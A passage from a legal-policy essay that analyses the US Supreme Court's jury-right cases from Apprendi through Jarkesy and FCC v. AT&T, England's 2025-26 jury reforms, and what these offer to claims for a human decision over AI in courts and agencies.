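| *Ice* (2009) | Scalia, Souter, Thomas, Roberts | Stevens, Ginsburg, Kennedy, Breyer, Alito |
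| *Alleyne* (2013) | Thomas, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan | Scalia, Kennedy, Roberts, Alito |
| *Erlinger* (21 June 2024) | Gorsuch, Roberts, Thomas, Barrett, Sotomayor, Kagan | Kavanaugh, Alito, Jackson |
| *Jarkesy* (27 June 2024) | Gorsuch, Roberts, Thomas, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Alito | Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson |
| *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) | Thomas | The other eight |

Chenoweth points out in *Using Its Sixth Sense* that the majority in the early sentencing cases consisted of the Court's three most liberal justices and its two firmest conservatives. In *Jarkesy*, the justices instead split by the party of the president who had appointed them. Four of them had voted the other way on whether a jury was required six days before, in *Erlinger*, the case about earlier burglaries. Sotomayor and Kagan voted to require a jury for the burglar in *Erlinger* but not for the fund manager in *Jarkesy*,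 and Kavanaugh and Alito did the reverse.

The opinions seldom connect the sentencing cases with the agency-penalty cases. In a footnote in *Jarkesy*, though, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) cited an article by the law professor Vikram Amar, who thought *Atlas Roofing* had inverted the logic of *Apprendi*, since juries matter most as a check on the state. The majority listed this among several criticisms of *Atlas Roofing* but took no position on it.

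### History and the originalists

Scalia and Thomas were originalists, who try to read the Constitution as people understood it when it was adopted. If that method decided their votes, they should have supported juries whenever there was historical evidence for doing so, even when this helped criminals. Political scientists often prefer the "attitudinal model", in which justices vote according to their politics.

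Rachel Barkow, a law professor, compared that model with ten years of the Court's criminal cases, from the 1994 term through the 2003 term. Rappaport quotes her results in *Originalism and Ideology*. The five conservatives disagreed among themselves in 55 cases that did not involve the death penalty. Scalia, O'Connor and Kennedy each voted for the defendant in 24 of these, and Thomas did so in 18. Scalia and Thomas were therefore no more likely in general to side with defendants than O'Connor and Kennedy, the two conservatives who dissented most prominently in *Blakely*. But in several of the most important constitutional cases, the originalists voted for the defendant and the more pragmatic conservatives voted for the government.

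Fisher (2013), in *Originalism as an Anchor for the Sixth Amendment*, adds that the same five justices led the Court in strengthening a defendant's right to confront witnesses. Both rights are in the Sixth Amendment and have a long history, which is good evidence that originalism mattered to Scalia and Thomas. Rappaport believes that justices mostly vote their ideology when they care about the outcome, but makes an exception for those strongly committed to a legal view, such as Scalia and Thomas.

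Originalism cannot explain the other three votes, since Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg were not originalists. It also gave less certain answers in the harder cases. Fisher, who represented Blakely, thought *Apprendi* fairly easy because New Jersey had created what amounted to an aggravated crime. But sentencing guidelines are a modern invention, so he could not cite any old case that settled *Blakely*, and instead asked the Court to apply *Apprendi*'s rule to new circumstances. *The Blakely Revolution, Justice Scalia, and the Living Constitution*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, raises the question of how two originalists could accept such reasoning, which resembles the approach they usually opposed.

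Originalists also disagreed with each other. Scalia voted against juries on mandatory minimums in both *Harris* and *Alleyne*, while Thomas voted for them. In *Ice*, the majority relied on history, but Scalia and Thomas both dissented. In *FCC v. AT&T*, Thomas dissented alone, although he and Gorsuch had both wanted to go further than the majority in *Jarkesy*. Originalism explains how a defendant could win two conservative votes in 2000, but it does not predict the Court's refusals to extend the jury right in *Ice* and *FCC v. AT&T*.

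### New justices

The majority in the sentencing cases changed suddenly between *Almendarez-Torres* and *Jones* because Justice Thomas switched sides. He later wrote that his earlier vote had been a mistake. New appointments cannot explain the sudden change, because the same nine justices sat from 1994 to 2005. Appointments may still have mattered over a longer period. Only three of the justices who decided *McMillan* in 1986 were still on the Court in 2000, and four of the five justices in the *Apprendi* majority had joined the Court in between.

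When President George W. Bush promised more justices like Scalia and Thomas, Fisher was delighted because he expected two more votes for his clients. He later concluded that Roberts and Alito had taken the same positions as Rehnquist and O'Connor, the justices they replaced. In the sentencing cases that was true of Alito but much less so of Roberts, who voted for the defendant in *Cunningham* and *Ice*. The defendant lost *Ice* because Stevens and Ginsburg left the old majority.

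It is unclear why Ginsburg and Stevens left the *Apprendi* majority. Ginsburg's opinion emphasised a state's right to run its own criminal courts. *Oregon v. Ice* (2009), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that this reasoning contradicts *Apprendi*. Chenoweth notes that neither Ginsburg nor Stevens had joined O'Connor's dissents, which made similar arguments. He suggests that Ginsburg may have included the argument about state courts to satisfy Kennedy and Breyer, whose votes she needed.

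Appointments explain *Jarkesy* much better. Donald Trump's three appointees all joined the majority, and the three justices appointed by Democrats all dissented. But a wish to weaken agencies does not alone explain the majority's votes, because two years later five of the six conservatives voted for the FCC and against the phone companies. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) notes that this decision went against a series of rulings in which the conservative Court had reduced agencies' authority.

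### New powers for officials

Both lines of cases followed an increase in what officials could do without a jury. Fisher traces the sentencing cases to the 1980s, when legislators began to label aggravating facts as sentencing factors. Binding guidelines then gave those facts fixed consequences. In his *Jarkesy* concurrence, Gorsuch treats the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a similar turning point for the SEC.

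If the Court acted because officials had gained a binding power, it should have held back where they had not. This explanation fits both of the Court's refusals to intervene better than the others do. Judges had decided whether prison terms would run consecutively since before the founding, and Oregon's law restricted that power. The FCC could not make anyone pay until the government had won in court.

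But the timing is a problem for this explanation. The Court knew what the new procedures could do when it upheld Pennsylvania's sentencing factor in 1986 and federal judges' use of acquitted conduct in 1997. In 1977, it had also unanimously approved fines imposed by an agency that did not have the option of seeking them in court. By the time the Court ruled against the SEC, the agency had stopped sending most contested fraud cases to its own judges. The new powers gave defendants a reason to object, but defendants could not win until five justices agreed with them.

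### Who files the briefs, and who pays

Organised groups helped bring the cases before those justices. In the sentencing cases, these were mainly groups of defence lawyers, such as the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which supported Blakely. Federal defenders, whom the government pays to represent people who can't afford a lawyer, also brought many challenges. Law schools contribute too. Fisher, for example, became co-director of a Supreme Court clinic at Stanford.

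Business and libertarian groups dominated the outside support for Jarkesy's side in *Jarkesy*. The Supreme Court's docket lists 22 outside briefs in the week after Jarkesy's lawyers filed theirs. The filers included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, bankers' associations, two energy companies, 18 states led by West Virginia, and a group that included Elon Musk and Mark Cuban, who had both fought the SEC. The SEC's supporters included the consumer group Public Citizen and an association of state securities regulators.

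Some of the groups had further cases in mind. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, filed its brief with Sun Valley Orchards, the farm whose own case reached the Court in 2026. The wireless industry's trade association filed a brief the year before the FCC fined the carriers. Little (2023) had predicted in *The SEC's Bleak House of Cards* that Jarkesy's name would become shorthand for a landmark decision. The article was published by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, another group that fights agencies in court.

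The docket lists the groups that filed these briefs but not their funders. The Court's rules require groups to disclose certain payments for a particular brief, but not their general donors. Some connections are well known. For example, the industrialist Charles Koch helped found both the Cato Institute and Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation filed a brief in *Jarkesy*.

The Chamber's support for juries is fairly selective. Joseffer and Brookins (2026), two of its lawyers, say in *The Right to a Jury Trial* that much of the Chamber's earlier work on juries aimed to keep unreliable expert witnesses away from them. The Chamber helped persuade the Supreme Court to make trial judges screen all expert evidence, not just scientific evidence. It presents this screening as protecting juries from bad experts, but the screening also lets judges decide more of what jurors hear when people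 sue companies.

The two movements worked together against sentencing based on acquitted conduct. When Erick Osby challenged a sentence that a judge had tripled because of such conduct, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed a joint brief with the defence lawyers' association, according to Americans for Prosperity's *Diverse coalition urges Supreme Court to end acquitted conduct sentencing*. The free-market R Street Institute joined them, and later supported Dayonta McClinton, the man acquitted over the shooting of a fellow robber. Dan Greenberg of the Cato Institute worked on its briefs for both causes in 2026, supporting Keith Pharms in April, with a co-author from the Pacific Legal Foundation, and Sun Valley in August.

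Despite this alliance's support, the Court refused to hear *Osby*, *McClinton* and *Pharms*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says it filed a brief for the phone companies in February 2026, after filing five earlier in the same litigation. The companies lost eight to one. In *Ice*, several states filed a brief for Oregon, opposing a larger role for the jury, and the majority shared their concerns. Groups can find suitable defendants and supply arguments, but their record suggests they have little power to change a justice's mind.

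### A right that few people use

A more cynical explanation is that the Court was willing to declare these rights because most cases end in a plea or a settlement, so few people would use them. If so, the Court would act when a ruling would cause little disruption and stop when it would cause too much.

*Blakely* does not fit this explanation well, because nobody knew in June 2004 that the Court would make the federal guidelines advisory. The majority ruled as it did despite the dissenters' warning that hundreds of thousands of sentences might be in doubt.

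But on the same day as *Blakely*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the effect of its jury rulings in *Schriro v. Summerlin* (2004). An Arizona judge had sentenced Warren Summerlin to death after finding the aggravating facts himself, which *Ring* later held to be a jury's job. The Court refused to apply *Ring* to prisoners whose appeals had already ended. The *Blakely* majority split on this question. Scalia, who wrote both opinions, and Thomas voted with three of *Blakely*'s dissenters, while Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg dissented.

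The risk of disruption also helps to explain both refusals. In *Ice*, the majority worried that a ruling for the defendant would threaten many other decisions by judges, including orders for drug treatment and community service, and might require trials in two stages. A ruling for AT&T could have upset similar penalties under other statutes. A ban on the use of acquitted conduct in sentencing would affect only a few hundred federal defendants a year, yet the Court has repeatedly declined to consider one. The fear of disruption explains some of the places where the Court stopped, but the prospect of little disruption is a much weaker explanation of why it began returning fact-finding to juries.

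### Mistakes and public demand

The courts relied on almost no evidence that judges or agencies made more mistakes than juries. Summerlin's lawyers argued that juries were more accurate because group discussion cancels out individual oddities and jurors don't see inadmissible evidence. Scalia answered that every such argument could be matched by one that juries were less accurate, such as that jurors tend to get confused about legal standards. He wrote that juries might well be more accurate, but that the evidence was "too equivocal" to show that judges were seriously less accurate.

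Fisher similarly argues that the common law gave these decisions to juries more because they could spare someone a punishment they thought too harsh than because they were better at finding facts. Sparing people such punishments would justify having a jury even if a judge made fewer errors.

In *Jarkesy*, only Gorsuch, in his concurrence, mentioned that the SEC won more often before its own judges than in court. He also repeated a report that one of those judges had told defendants during settlement talks that he had never ruled against the agency's enforcement division. Roberts's majority opinion did not depend on either point. The sentencing majority did care about mistakes in principle, since the higher standard of proof in criminal cases exists to prevent wrongful punishment, but it did not require anyone to show that judges were making them.

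There is also little sign that the public demanded these rulings. Congress had made the guidelines binding and widened the SEC's in-house powers. In *Summerlin*, 16 states asked the Court not to reopen old death sentences. *Jarkesy* had more support from elected officials, including 18 states that filed a brief, but the bill to extend the ruling to every agency came later.

### England and Wales

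Parliament can restrict jury trial in England and Wales by passing an ordinary law, and no court can strike that law down. People who want to keep juries therefore have to persuade politicians.

In December 2025, David Lammy, then justice secretary, proposed that judges sitting alone, instead of with a jury, should try many cases in the Crown Court, which hears serious crimes. The plan covered offences that magistrates could also have tried and that were likely to bring a sentence of three years or less, according to *Government course change WON'T give us back our jury trials* (The Whip Line, 2026). Magistrates are mostly trained volunteers and sit without a jury. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who had reviewed the courts for the government, had recommended that two magistrates sit with the judge in such cases.

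The UK government wanted to reduce the queue of Crown Court cases, which has since reached a record of nearly 81,000. It introduced the Courts and Tribunals Bill on 25 February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill 2024-26* (2026). New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026) reported in March that 3,236 people had signed a letter against the jury plan, including 22 retired judges and more than 300 senior barristers. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 304 votes to 203, although ten Labour members rebelled and 90 did not vote. The Jury Alliance's campaign website, *No Juries, No Justice*, called juries a protection against biased judges and political interference, much as American defenders of juries do.

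On 4 October, the new justice secretary, Alex Norris, dropped the proposal for judges to sit alone in those cases, citing the "strength of feeling" against it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). The plan had seemed likely to survive a change of prime minister, as Magistrates' Blog's *Jury Reforms Remain on the Table* (2026) had reported the day before that Norris meant to press ahead.

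Evidence about how courts perform had more influence in Britain than in the American cases. A House of Commons committee had concluded that the government should have provided firmer evidence that trials without juries would save time. According to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*, the government said it had considered the committee's findings and objections from members of both Houses before changing its plan.

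The rest of the bill still restricts juries. Judges alone could try long and technical fraud cases. Defendants accused of offences that either a magistrates' court or the Crown Court can hear would lose their right to insist on the Crown Court, so magistrates could keep the case and try it without a jury. Magistrates could also impose sentences of up to 18 months, or possibly 24, compared with 12 now. By late November, the legal charity JUSTICE, which opposes the restrictions, had prepared a briefing for the bill's report stage in the House of Lords, one of the last steps before it can become law. An American legislature could not make the same change, because the Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury for all but petty offences.

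## What the rulings offer to claims for a human decision over AI

Every official whose fact-finding the Supreme Court limited in these cases was a person. Software now does some of the same work, such as scoring offenders before sentencing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reasoned that if the Sixth Amendment stops a judge from taking a jury's place, it must also stop a machine. That follows, but the argument covers only people who would have had a right to a jury anyway. Most people who object to automated decisions want a person to look at their case, which is less than a jury.

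### Existing claims

The best-known version of this right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The regulation also does not cover criminal investigations.

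The word "solely" limits the right further. Under EU guidance that Huq describes, Article 22 does not apply once a person has meaningfully reviewed the machine's output, but the regulation contains no standard for judging the quality of the review. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company Schufa. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

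According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it is no longer framed as a right. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change.

The EU's AI Act covers courts more directly. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and it treats similar tools in arbitration the same way. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, and the Act's preamble says that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Council of the EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026 that postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted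 Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

The United States has no general equivalent, but some states have narrower rules. A 2025 Virginia law requires a human decision-maker for bail, sentencing, parole and other criminal justice decisions. In California, a health insurer cannot let AI alone refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, and a doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision.

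Some scholars doubt that a right to a human decision is worth having. Huq considers whether it would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, give them individual treatment, or benefit the wider legal system. He concludes that none of these aims justifies a general right, since human decisions are often inaccurate and opaque too. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that does not rely on flawed data and meets accepted performance standards. Adam-Prassl concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) that Article 22 has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and that the law should find other ways to support human agency. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), prefer a right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process.

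Huq did think machines were unsuited to questions with a moral element, which excluded much of what courts do. But he based that limit on the abilities of 2020 technology, and he was writing mainly about tools that make statistical predictions. Language models now draft whole rulings, so the limit excludes less of courts' work than it did then.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing an offender with a similar group. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales.

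The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them among his reasons for refusing probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

Loomis objected that the developer kept its method secret, so he could not test the scores, and that he was being punished for what people like him had done. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may be one consideration, but it cannot be the determining one. Every report that contains a score must also warn the judge that:

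- the developer has kept secret how the program weighs its factors
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk
- it needs constant monitoring as populations change

The ban on letting a score decide the sentence is hard to enforce. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted that other factors supported it. Justice Scalia had raised a similar problem with appeals after *Booker*, where a judge might only need to recite the right words for a sentence to survive.

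The jury cases would not have helped Loomis, because the crimes he admitted carried up to seventeen and a half years. He also complained that the judge had treated the shooting as an aggravating factor, although prosecutors had dropped the related charges and he still denied any part in it. A right to a human decision would not have helped with that complaint, because the judge had made the finding himself.

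### What courts and agencies let AI do

In most uses that courts and agencies have disclosed, AI recommends or drafts and a person signs. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. One in three judges let their chambers staff use AI. The true figures may be higher, because judges who rely heavily on AI may have preferred not to answer.

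State courts are testing more ambitious tools, including an "AI clerk" from the start-up Learned Hand that writes research memos and drafts orders. The company says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use it (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported that six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys were using it, mainly in civil cases. The court said it was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, but its contract allows tests on live cases and covers some criminal matters, including motions to exclude evidence. The court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so people may never learn that AI drafted most of a ruling against them.

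Someone who suspects that a judge relied on AI may struggle to get a remedy. A man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to decide a matter in his case. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit because judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, even if the allegation is true (law professor Eugene Volokh, *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order*, Reason, 2026). The man could still raise the objection on appeal in the state courts.

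Nevada's employment department planned to have AI read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputed unemployment claims and recommend whether to approve, deny or change the benefit. A human referee would then sign or revise the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the aim of cutting the time for a ruling "from three hours to five minutes". If the five minutes include the referee's review, the referee would not have time to read the transcript of even a short hearing.

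Private arbitration has gone further in letting AI make the first decision. The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, offers an "AI Arbitrator", trained on past awards, for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. The AI Arbitrator had not yet produced an award by March 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

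### One AI penalty under four designs

The jury cases suggest four ways to divide the work between a machine and people. Suppose a woman repairs and sells used laptops online. A federal agency's AI system compares her sales with her purchase records and concludes that she advertised 80 laptops with old batteries as having new ones. The penalty is $500 for each laptop, or $40,000. She admits doing this with 30 of them. The other 50 did have new batteries, but she bought those batteries for cash from a shop that has since closed, and she has no receipts. The correct penalty is therefore $15,000.

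**A human finds every decisive fact.** This is the *Blakely* design. The seller's own admissions support a penalty of $15,000, and the agency can't charge more unless a person (in *Blakely*, a jury) finds that she lied about the other 50. The system can still pick out the suspicious sales, and she can explain the cash purchases and call buyers as witnesses. But lawmakers could avoid this requirement, as Justice O'Connor predicted in *Apprendi*, by setting a penalty of up to $40,000 for any seller who misdescribes even one laptop. Her admission would then allow any penalty up to that amount, and the AI could choose the figure.

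**The output is advice.** Under the *Booker* design, an official receives the AI's report, may reject it and sets the penalty. She benefits only if the official looks into the 50 batteries instead of accepting the AI's total. *Booker* required more of judges. The guidelines gave a sentencing range based on the facts, but a judge still had to hold a hearing and decide what the facts were. An official who gets both the facts and a recommended penalty from the same program has much less left to do.

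**The software's output is binding, and a court reviews it with deference.** The seller must pay unless judges find too little evidence in the record. The missing receipts would probably be enough to support the penalty, so she could lose without any person having decided that she lied. *Jarkesy* forbids this design here because the accusation is close to common-law fraud and the money is a punishment. If the agency instead accused her of failing to keep a receipt for every battery, the rule would look more like the trench standards in *Atlas Roofing*, and the agency could probably fine her itself. The statute and due process, not the right to a jury, would then determine whether the agency could leave that decision to software.

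**The AI's output binds nobody until a new trial.** Under the *FCC v. AT&T* design, the seller can ignore the order. To collect, the government has to sue, and a jury decides about the batteries as if the AI had found nothing. If the government doesn't sue, she pays nothing, even though she owes $15,000.

| Design | Who decides about the 50 batteries | If she does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
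| Human finds the facts (*Blakely*) | A jury | She owes $15,000 | Lawmakers can raise the basic maximum |
| Advice (*Booker*) | An official who has the AI's report | She owes whatever the official signs | The official may not check |
| Binding, with limited review (*Jarkesy*) | The AI, in effect | She owes $40,000 | Reviewing judges can uphold a mistake |
| Fresh trial first (*FCC v. AT&T*) | A jury, if the government sues | She owes nothing unless the government wins in court | She may pay without knowing she can refuse |

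How much the last design helps her depends largely on whether she understands the order. AT&T and Verizon had excellent lawyers, and they still paid the FCC. A laptop seller who gets an official demand for $40,000 is even less likely to realize that she can ignore it. AI also makes such demands easy to produce in bulk. The FCC investigated a handful of large carriers, but an agency with a good program could send out a hundred thousand orders and collect from everyone who was frightened or confused. An agency that used this design for small penalties would need to state plainly that nobody has to pay before a trial.

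If the government did sue, she might still give in. Even if she won completely on the 50 batteries, she would pay more than the penalty she was fighting: $45,000, including $30,000 in legal fees that she could not recover.

### Whether people check the advice

Courts and agencies are mostly adopting the *Booker* design, which works only if the person exercises independent judgement. One of the Los Angeles judges who spoke to CalMatters worried that colleagues would treat the AI's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. Federal sentencing lends that worry some support, since sentences have mostly moved with the guideline ranges even though judges are free to ignore them.

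The best evidence on algorithms is more reassuring. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss court. The first randomised trial with real judges covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a risk assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, though they would probably have reached some of the same decisions without it. The assessment made no significant difference to how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or restricted people who did not.

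Other studies suggest that judges do not simply obey algorithms. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. In a laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance, but they caution that good studies are few and cover only a small number of tools, nearly all of them American.

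But overriding an algorithm helps only if people do it in the right cases. A study of 62 bail judges found that some beat the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse than the algorithm and jailed too many people with out-of-state addresses, although those addresses were weak predictors of risk. In Virginia, judges departed from the algorithm in ways that lengthened black offenders' sentences.

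These results may not carry over to language models. A judge who disagrees with a risk score can write a different order, but a language model's draft ruling comes with reasons and citations, and a judge who rejects it has to redo that work. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far with a language model for judges, which randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and, instead of that training, a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

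The specific training quadrupled use of the assistant. It also steered judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch. Appeals fell slightly in districts with more of the trained judges, and the quality of written opinions rose slightly. These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether judges notice when the assistant is wrong. To test that, researchers would have to plant errors in drafts and count how many the judges corrected.

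Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed an intern's use of AI for a flawed court opinion and banned the technology from his chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

### Limits of the analogy

The jury right protects people against decision-makers the government controls, human or not. Carol Fox Foelak, the SEC judge in Jarkesy's case, heard thirteen witnesses and gave the case far more human attention than Nevada's referees would give an unemployment claim, but the Supreme Court still held that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury. The constitutional problem would have been the same if she had merely signed a program's recommendation.

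The cases therefore support a demand for an independent decision-maker better than a demand for a human one. For AI, that would mean asking who chose the program, who can adjust it and whether the accused person can test it. An agency that chooses and adjusts its own software has more control over the result than it had over an administrative law judge, who had some legal protection against dismissal. A jury can also refuse to convict when it thinks the law too harsh, and nobody is likely to build that power into a program an agency uses to collect fines.

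The public rights exception is a bigger difficulty, because it means the jury rulings offer least to the people whom automated decisions are most likely to affect. Huq expected machines to be most useful where officials make huge numbers of similar decisions and keep good records, as in welfare. Most cases that federal agencies decide are benefits claims, and *Jarkesy* leaves those, like immigration cases, to officials.

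Those people have to rely on due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before it stops their payments. Huq thinks it arguably makes little sense to call something a "hearing" if no person hears or reads the arguments. That argument helps a benefits claimant more than anything in *Blakely* or *Jarkesy* does.

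The AT&T design would also need to change for benefits. It protected the phone companies because they held the money and could wait for the government to act, but a claimant who does nothing after a refusal gets no money. The equivalent protection would be to keep paying an existing benefit until a person has reviewed the AI's decision to stop it.

People may rarely use even a strong right. Almost all federal defendants plead guilty, and most people facing the SEC settle. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions with a person's consent, which a company can request at sign-up. Huq thought companies might begin to collect that consent routinely.

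### The case for letting AI decide

Delay is the strongest reason to use AI. Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%) in a district with typical exposure to JudgeGPT and its training. A right to a human decision does little for someone who waits years for the decision, as Jarkesy did at the SEC.

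The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35 to 45% for the parties. The figure comes from the seller, and the service had issued no awards by March 2026, but even half that saving would let some people pursue claims they now have to drop.

Software should also be more consistent than federal judges, whose sentences have varied more since *Booker*. Researchers could give a program the same file a thousand times, or change only the defendant's race, and compare the results. Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company Learned Hand, told CalMatters that the advantage over humans was that "we can test it". At the time, his company had not published its own test results.

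A consistent program that is wrong will make the same mistake in every similar case. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the flaws of human judgement do not by themselves justify replacing it, since decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms handle badly. Two of Huq's examples show how hard it is to generalise. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she lost housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. But when Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that located dangerous water pipes, under pressure from residents, the people who took over found far fewer of them. The law professor Cary Coglianese sides with Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and suggests that the public may eventually demand AI decisions.

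An agency could combine the speed of AI with a right to a human decision. AI would decide first, and anyone who objected would get a free hearing before an independent person, who would start afresh. If 5% of 100,000 people objected, the agency would need 5,000 hearings. The laptop seller could explain her cash purchases without spending $30,000 on a lawyer. The agency would also have to promise not to seek a higher penalty from people who asked for a hearing. Otherwise, most of them would accept the AI's figure to avoid risking a higher penalty, the same reason most defendants plead guilty.
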